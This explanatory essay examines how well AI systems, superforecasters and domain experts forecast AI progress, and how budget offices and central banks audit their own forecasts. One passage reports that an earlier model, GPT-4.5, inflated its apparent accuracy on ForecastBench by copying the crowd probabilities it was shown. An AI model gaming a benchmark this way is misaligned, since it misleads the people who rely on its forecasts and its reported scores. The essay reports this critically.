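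The spring season had 99 shared questions, on subjects from petrol prices to court cases. The gap between the bots and the professionals could be due to chance. That does not prove they were equal, but the range of uncertainty is narrow. At worst the bots were about five points behind, roughly the difference between a forecast of 70% and one of 67%. The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, professionals would have taken nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard. By summer they took six, including the first four (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

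The other comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with Tetlock as an adviser. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting sites. On the forecasting-site questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI had done before.

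This evidence is weaker than Metaculus's because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' work, criticized the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, when its own trials had shown that teams do better, and that they had hardly updated their answers. It also objected to the questions, including one on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

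Good Judgment's most serious objection concerns copying. On questions from forecasting sites, the AI systems see the site's own probability from ten days before their answer is due, as *The Copier Line* explains, and a system that repeats this number will appear as accurate as the crowd. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, did almost exactly that, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in raising this because its product competes with the bots, but the objection is sound. Copying can't explain the Metaculus results, where the professionals' forecasts were hidden from the bots, although the bots could still read other people's forecasts online. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals were winning by a large margin, which was true of the seasons Metaculus had published by July but not after the spring results came out in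 September.

AI systems now forecast ordinary public events about as well as very good human forecasters. Officials more often need conditional forecasts, like the ones Newsom could have asked for about signing or vetoing SB 1047. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander interviewed think the systems still trail the top superforecasters.

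Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win, so the forecast doesn't show what effect their policies would have. Researchers at the institute are now testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Alexander also writes that good forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

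### A million forecasts

In October 2026 the journal *PNAS* published the largest study so far of public forecasting sites. Dickerson, Shinitzky and three colleagues at Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects over ten years. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes their main finding that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. On average, then, officials can treat a 70% forecast on one of these sites as a 70% chance.

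There were exceptions in subjects that governments care about. בליזובסקי (2026) reports in the Hebrew-language *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* that the sites gave probabilities that were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Users can correct for errors that consistently run in one direction, provided the pattern continues.

Like the daily 30% forecast of rain, though, a calibrated market can be useless. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of one that puts every sports team at 50% in every game, and is perfectly calibrated because half of them win. The Brier score separates calibration from usefulness, because it splits into three parts:

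Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how far the forecasts sort events into groups that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, and for games with two equal sides it is 0.25. Decker's lazy market has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A second market gives one side a 100% chance of winning every game and is wrong in 1% of them. Its calibration error is 0.0001 and its resolution is 0.2401, so it scores 0.01. It is slightly worse calibrated than Decker's market but far more useful. A million calibrated forecasts therefore show that the sites' probabilities are reliable, but not how much they add to what an informed official already knows.

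### What a cheap forecast lacks

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, argues that the main difficulty has been that decision-makers don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome, rather than that forecasts are inaccurate. They want to know why the outcome is likely and what would change its probability. AI systems may help, because an official can easily keep asking them questions and get reasons with each answer. That could resolve Obama's complaint about bare numbers.

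A more accurate forecasting website would not give an official a respected name to cite if a decision goes wrong. Rao notes in *Revenge of the Experts* that policymakers still turn to experts when a crisis breaks. An improvement of a few hundredths in a website's Brier score seems unlikely to change that. Alexander finds it hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously at all. He expects the users of AI-generated forecasts about AI to be people in the AI safety movement, who already believed in forecasting.

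Weather forecasting suggests that institutional standing and a forecasting record can go together. The US National Hurricane Center publishes its errors every year, and a mayor who orders an evacuation based on its forecast faces little blame if the storm turns away. The centre's reputation protects the mayor, and that reputation rests partly on a long public record. But the centre is also a government body that people have relied on for decades, and its forecasts can be checked within days. No public body with similar standing yet issues scored forecasts about AI.

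## Scoring AI experts against superforecasters, 2022 to 2026

A government that wanted scored forecasts about AI could ask people who study AI or people who have proved good at forecasting other things. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has asked both groups the same questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people for a tournament lasting several months. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, some that would be settled within two or three years and some about 2100. The organisers could not check the long-range forecasts in time to pay people, so they rewarded participants for how well they predicted what the others would say. Participants also tried to persuade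 each other, with money offered for success, but few changed their views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. Among the superforecaster and expert groups, the most and least accurate were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which is like ranking third from the bottom in a class of a hundred.

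Individual participants, however, did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the recent trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Tetlock had found much the same with political experts. The questions favored these rules, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

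The two groups did differ on AI. The institute examined four outcomes that came about, to which the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Three were scores on standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

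Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions but less accurate on the climate questions. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, experts forecast a price of $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. In both fields, experts expected technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only in AI. They may have understood AI better, or they may have been optimistic, as specialists usually are, about a field that happened to advance quickly. The four AI questions aren't enough to tell which, especially since the same burst of progress in language models decided all of them.

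### Two ways to score the olympiad forecasts

The experts gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The superforecasters' forecast was worse, by an amount that depends on the scoring rule.

The experts gave what happened a probability of 0.086, and the superforecasters gave it 0.023. Their Brier penalties are (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 and (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, so the superforecasters did 14% worse. The logarithmic penalty is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, without the minus sign. It is 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters, who did 54% worse on this measure.

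The table shows the extra penalty that superforecasters paid on each of the four outcomes, treating each as a yes-or-no question.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.12 | 1.32 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.77 |

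On the olympiad, the superforecasters trailed the experts by their smallest margin under the Brier score but by their largest under the logarithmic score. The reverse was true for QuALITY. The Brier penalty for one question cannot exceed 1, so a forecaster who gives a very low probability to an event that happens is already near the maximum, and an even lower probability adds little. The logarithmic penalty has no limit and depends on ratios, so halving the probability always adds 0.69, whether from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

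An official who has to prepare for unlikely events should probably care about the ratio. Suppose a ministry can spend $1 million now to avoid a $20 million loss if an event happens. The spending is worthwhile if the event's probability is above 5%. The ministry should therefore prepare if the forecast is 8.6% and wait if it is 2.3%, though the two forecasts' Brier scores hardly differ.

The ratio of the two forecasts is 3.7, so the olympiad result should raise the odds that the experts had the better picture of AI by a factor of 3.7. This works like Goldman's ratio for a second witness. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that figure is wrong because the outcomes were not independent.

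Both groups did worse on these four outcomes than if they had answered 50% each time, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25. The experts averaged 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. All four outcomes happened, so anyone inclined to say yes would have done well on them. A test that is fair to the superforecasters would need to include AI questions where progress fell short.

### Forecasting contests on benchmarks

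Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores on the forecasting site Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH test in June 2022 to be about 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an early Metaculus tournament with prize money had also underestimated progress on such tests.

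A year later, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts from the persuasion tournament, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with the Metaculus crowd's latest forecasts. The crowd gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95% confidence range and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts' range. The outcomes published in 2025 confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters.

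Some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing about new results earlier. In mid-2022 a Google system called Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. In the first stage of the tournament, around the same time, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the score would still be below 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have heard about Minerva sooner, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time. One participant commented under Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew how well GPT-4 had done months before the public did. This hardly counts against experts as advisers, since hearing results early is useful to a legislator, but it suggests that their advantage would shrink if superforecasters had the same information.

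Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. A year earlier, informal conversations had led him to think they were even more cautious than ordinary forecasters. Experts did better in the tournament, where they gave numerical forecasts and could earn a little money for accuracy. Testimony at a Senate hearing is more like those conversations than like a tournament forecast.

By early 2025, people who followed AI closely were forecasting its test scores well. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about what would happen in AI by the end of that year, and the research group Epoch AI helped analyse the answers. Most respondents were junior, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

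| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
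| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of test scores, although a one-year horizon is easier than the tournament's. The respondents were less accurate about risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30% for the risk that they would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The respondents underestimated the weapons rating, which concerned the same danger that Amodei had described to the Senate two years before.

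In this survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate in their one-year forecasts than people who expected it later, so a senator couldn't use that accuracy to choose between the two camps.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of a kind that governments have not set up. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they deliberately recruited the prominent experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The 339 experts include much-cited computer scientists, well-known economists, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. The institute chose these experts for their credentials and then began to build a track record for them. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer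 the same questions.

The panel answers a new survey about once a month. For a quantity such as a test score, people give a central forecast and usually a low and a high figure, with a 25% chance that the truth falls below the low figure and a 25% chance that it falls above the high one. They also write down their reasons. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on average, though individuals within each group differed widely. If that holds, a committee that invites one economist, one engineer and one think-tank researcher gets less variety than it expects. Experts also expected somewhat faster progress than superforecasters did, and much faster progress than the public did.

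The panel's best-known early figure was partly a mistake. The institute had written three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and first reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's members would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality.

The chance of rapid progress is different from the share of the panel expected to say it happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows this with examples like the following. If an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to see it even if it doesn't, the best answer to LEAP's question is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. An expert who answers 23% may therefore think the chance of rapid progress is much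 lower than that. One of the superforecasters also admitted misreading the question, which was more than three pages long.

The institute corrected its report, though it had a good reason for asking the question that way. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but votes can be counted, so a forecast of the vote can be scored. titotal agreed that the panel needs such questions and suggested also asking people directly for their own view. The error affected one of eighteen questions, but it is a useful warning. A minister might have quoted the number as the experts' considered probability when it was actually their answer to a different question, and outsiders were the ones who noticed.

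Few of LEAP's questions have fallen due, but AI systems have already passed several of its forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts 75% and public 50%, both for 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
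| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | About level in July 2026 |

The coding result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents it as evidence that experts greatly underestimated progress, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant that one model had solved five. When the survey opened, the best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The FrontierMath result is stronger evidence. Only 23% of the experts had made a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI reached 90% more than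 four years early.

In the last two rows, the superforecasters were at least as close as the experts. They gave the earliest date for AI catching up with superforecasters, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out, but the Forecasting Research Institute judged AI and superforecasters level two years before that date. Because this question was about forecasting, the superforecasters were the domain experts.

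Superforecasters have also revised their forecasts faster than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. By May 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Superforecasters expected AI to outperform leading professionals at nearly all desk work in 2047, and experts in 2050. Skill at forecasting politics may carry over to AI slowly, through a willingness to revise, and may have been of little help at the start. Nobody can tell until more of these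 forecasts fall due.

### Who was closest to actual progress

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from a wider range of people with what happened over 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. Anyone who assumed that something a company leader promised in six months would take between six and 18 months would have predicted well.

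Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% a year earlier. He gives two reasons for underestimating it. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small. On many tests it is the same kind of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because early scores tend to multiply instead of growing by a fixed amount. This may be why the tournament's forecasters lost to simple trend lines.

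The comparison is informal. Todd chose the measures, and he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that others were too slow supports his own view. Company leaders are also hard to score, because they seldom give probabilities and it is easy to remember only the predictions that came true. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which was far too early, not just slightly.

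Still, the result is awkward for anyone who judges experts by their interests, as Goldman suggested doing. Company leaders need investors to believe in rapid progress, so a careful official would have discounted their predictions and ended up further from the truth. The discount was still reasonable, because by Goldman's ratio a prediction that a chief executive would make whether or not it was true is no evidence, even if it comes true.

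Company leaders see unreleased models and decide what to build next, so some of their statements are closer to plans than guesses. An official could have distinguished the plans from the guesses only by asking for dated, numerical forecasts over several years and checking whether the leaders ever lowered them.

### Forecasts about mathematics

The largest forecasting errors concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of that kind until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters still put the chance of it happening that year at 5%.

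In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

LEAP had asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert said 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. If the event happens, the 60% forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.16, while the 5% forecast for 2026 has a Brier penalty of 0.90 and a logarithmic penalty of 3.0.

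This makes the LEAP experts look better than they should. The question had only one deadline, so someone who expected the breakthrough in 2039 gets the same credit as someone who expected it in 2027. A panel has to ask about several dates to find out who expected a breakthrough early.

Hardly anyone predicted this progress. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, the Senate witness, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but so many people were making predictions that somebody was likely to be right, and one success is about as informative as one correct envelope in the coin-toss experiments.

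### Jobs and economic growth

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there has been none. However, the no-change rule would have predicted the same, so being right here is little evidence that a forecaster can predict a change.

Forecasts of AI use and revenue were too low, like those of test scores. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. The AI Digest's respondents, who were among the people most excited about AI, underestimated revenue by nearly half. Epoch AI found that many of them expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

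A finance minister would most like to know whether the economy will go on as normal once AI is this widely used. The experts' answers are cautious. The median expert in LEAP's fourth survey expected people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7% of new hires at the biggest technology companies through 2040, roughly the current level and half the 2019 level. Most of LEAP's economic questions resolve in 2030 or later, so there is no evidence yet on whether economists forecast these things better than engineers do.

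### Whose estimates of extinction to believe

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between persuasion tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the least accurate. The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term warnings to take seriously, but these results gave them no way to do so.

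The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should ignore these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, and they call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a democratic government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and "a good forecaster said 3%" is not a reason that people can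 examine.

They argue that a track record can't validate these estimates because overstating tiny risks barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes about a hundred million questions before the better one has a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability under 1%, and the average Brier penalty for overstating on those questions is about 0.00003, which is so small that luck on the other questions outweighs it.

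An organiser could use far fewer questions by giving both forecasters the same ones and asking only about events with a true probability under 1%. A rough calculation suggests that about a thousand would then be enough, which is a lot but not impossible. This test would expose people who exaggerate small risks in general, but it would not show that the others are right about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They wrote that if they had to trust one group, they would choose the forecasting experts, since past research had found domain experts less accurate. The tournament's results came out a year later and suggest the opposite for AI progress. This removes the reason for preferring the forecasters'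 0.38% to the experts' 3%, though it doesn't show that 3% is correct.

People who foresaw faster progress are not necessarily better judges of the danger. An estimate of extinction by 2100 depends on how likely very powerful AI is by then and how likely it is to kill everyone if it arrives. Test scores are mostly evidence about the first probability. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060. If they had been certain of it, their extinction estimate could have roughly doubled, to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely such AI is to kill everyone, unless faster progress also makes AI more dangerous by leaving less time to make it safe.

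One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development would be unnecessary or would even increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, and the same reader asked whether that range includes high ones. Another reader agreed with them and went further, arguing that there is no "do nothing" case to put a probability on, because AI companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. By contrast, it makes sense to ask how likely an asteroid is to hit us if we do nothing, because its path doesn't depend on us until we try to divert it.

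*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises governments to treat forecasts of advanced AI as scenarios to plan for, without first settling the dispute over how likely they are. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. This approach works for cheap preparations but helps less when a government has to decide whether to ban something, because that decision depends heavily on whether the risk is 3% or 0.03%.

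Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI milestones such as test results or economic effects. They think that a good record on earlier milestones is evidence about later ones, and Narayanan co-wrote LEAP's founding paper. Connecting these milestones to the risk of an AI catastrophe remains an open problem. The institute has tried to do so by bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply about that risk. One side put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most.

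The tournament's next batch of questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The logarithmic penalties will be 2.4 for the experts and 4.6 for the superforecasters if he has, and 0.09 and 0.01 if he has not.

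## Forecast audits, from budget offices to AI predictions

Governments already employ forecasters of taxes, spending and inflation who report their own mistakes every year. Although they don't forecast AI, their work shows how to do a forecast audit, which is a systematic check of past predictions against what happened.

### Budget offices that publish their errors

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the government's official economic forecasts since 2010, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. The latest assessment, *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), covers the 2024–25 financial year, when the government borrowed £152 billion. The OBR had forecast £85 billion two years ahead and £87 billion one year ahead. Both forecasts were about £65 billion too low.

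The OBR's staff then work out what caused the gap between forecast and outcome. Their forecasts have to assume that the government will keep to its announced policies, so part of the gap came from ministers' later decision to spend more on public services. Another part came from shocks that nobody could have predicted. Better models, data or assumptions could have prevented the rest. After energy prices jumped in 2022, for example, the OBR underestimated how far they would push up wages and then other prices, and it has since changed its models.

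A forecast can have a small overall error because larger errors in its components cancel out. In July 2020 the OBR's central scenario for the pandemic put borrowing in 2024–25 at £116 billion, closer to the actual figure than either of the later forecasts. But spending turned out £216 billion higher than in the scenario and tax receipts £180 billion higher, so the two errors mostly offset each other. Judged on borrowing alone, the OBR would seem to predict better five years ahead than one year ahead.

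The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes similar checks. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection of federal revenue for 2025 was $334 billion (6%) too low, which is about its average error since 1983. Its projection of spending was 2% too low, slightly better than average. Tariffs explain much of the revenue gap, since CBO had projected $76 billion from customs duties and the government collected $195 billion after raising tariffs early in 2025. Under a long-standing agreement with the budget committees, CBO does not try to predict such decisions. It also publishes the revenue error without customs duties (4%), but its main record includes them because the effects of such policy changes can be hard to separate from other causes.

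CBO also compares its economic forecasts, going back as far as 1976, with those of the president's administration and two groups of private forecasters (CBO, 2025). Such comparisons are fairer than counting errors, because a year of surprises makes everyone less accurate.

Publishing errors invites criticism. *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, used the annual review to argue that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong". That is true in the sense that nobody predicts trillions of dollars exactly, but Congress needs to know whether anyone else would have come closer. The piece could quote a 6% miss only because CBO had made a numerical forecast and then checked it.

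### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

In July 2023, after British inflation had peaked above 11%, the Bank of England's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke 2024), drew on about 60 interviews and three weeks inside the Bank. He also compared the Bank's record with those of six other central banks. The Bank's accuracy had fallen sharply, but the others' had fallen by about as much. He concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable during a pandemic and an energy crisis.

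He was more critical of the Bank's tools. Some important software was out of date, and staff had patched the system around the main economic model so often that they struggled to learn from their errors. They also tended to make each forecast by slightly adjusting the previous one, which could hide a real change in the economy. One of his 12 recommendations was for staff to regularly identify and explain significant errors.

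The Bank of England agreed to act on all 12, and in January 2026 it published a new kind of report, the *Forecast Evaluation Report*. The report found that the Bank's forecasts over the past decade had been at least as accurate as those of outside forecasters and several statistical models. In late 2022 inflation was more than eight percentage points above the mid-2021 forecasts, and staff attribute about half of that error to energy prices. They do not attribute all their errors to shocks, noting that their inflation and wage forecasts were repeatedly too low after 2022 and that their unemployment forecasts have tended to be too high since 2015. They also published their code so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.

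Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to drop its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as widening bands. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, wrote that the Bank would keep them for now and base them on its past errors. Since November 2025, each member of the committee that sets interest rates has also explained their view in a signed paragraph. The governor presented these changes as a milestone (Bailey (2025), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*). But the paragraphs don't have to include numbers, so the public still can't score members individually. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from economists and others who follow the Bank, and found them still debating whether it should copy the Federal Reserve's "dot plot", which shows where each policymaker expects interest rates to be.

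The Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, argues in the January report that the Bank should be judged on whether it keeps inflation near 2%. He sees forecasts as only a means to that end, so accuracy is not their main test. This is reasonable for a central bank, which has a published target that anyone can check. Advisers on AI have no such target, so the accuracy of their forecasts matters more.

These audits depend on conditions that are mostly missing for AI. The law requires both budget offices to forecast, and British law also requires the audit. CBO (2026) lists its accuracy reviews among its efforts to be transparent. Forecasters estimate the same quantities every year, and statisticians publish the actual figures within months. The institution takes the blame for a bad forecast, so individual economists don't have to risk their reputations. Most predictions about AI come from individuals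 who were not asked to make them checkable.

### How the writers of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-writers published in April 2025, is an exception because it gives many numbers for specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. A single storyline has no probabilities to score, so they estimated how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario. A result of 1 means that AI progressed as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

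For example, in the scenario a leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at an annual rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-Bench Verified, the test of real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.

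In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they revised this to a preliminary estimate of about 75%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

The overall figure depends on how they average. It was between 58% and 66% when they grouped predictions into categories, but counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the first method and explained why. They also had to choose which forecast to use when grading the length of software tasks AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had published, which contained a mistake. An outside examiner might well have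 used the published graph. They published all the quantitative grades in a spreadsheet, so readers can dispute them.

Even a rough estimate of the pace of AI progress is more useful to a planner than a verdict of right or wrong. *AI 2027* described AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028. They expected the advance to take longer than the arithmetic suggests, because growth in computing power should slow. The grading doesn't show whether they beat other forecasters, since that comparison would require others to have predicted the same numbers.

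Lifland and Kokotajlo mainly graded predictions about technology and business. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, published on 1 December, Nardo (2026) argued that a good record of predicting technical progress is little evidence of skill at predicting politics ("alpha" is investors' word for an edge over the market). Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. He admits that the propaganda was less widespread than he had feared, and the division did not happen. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI companies' work by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

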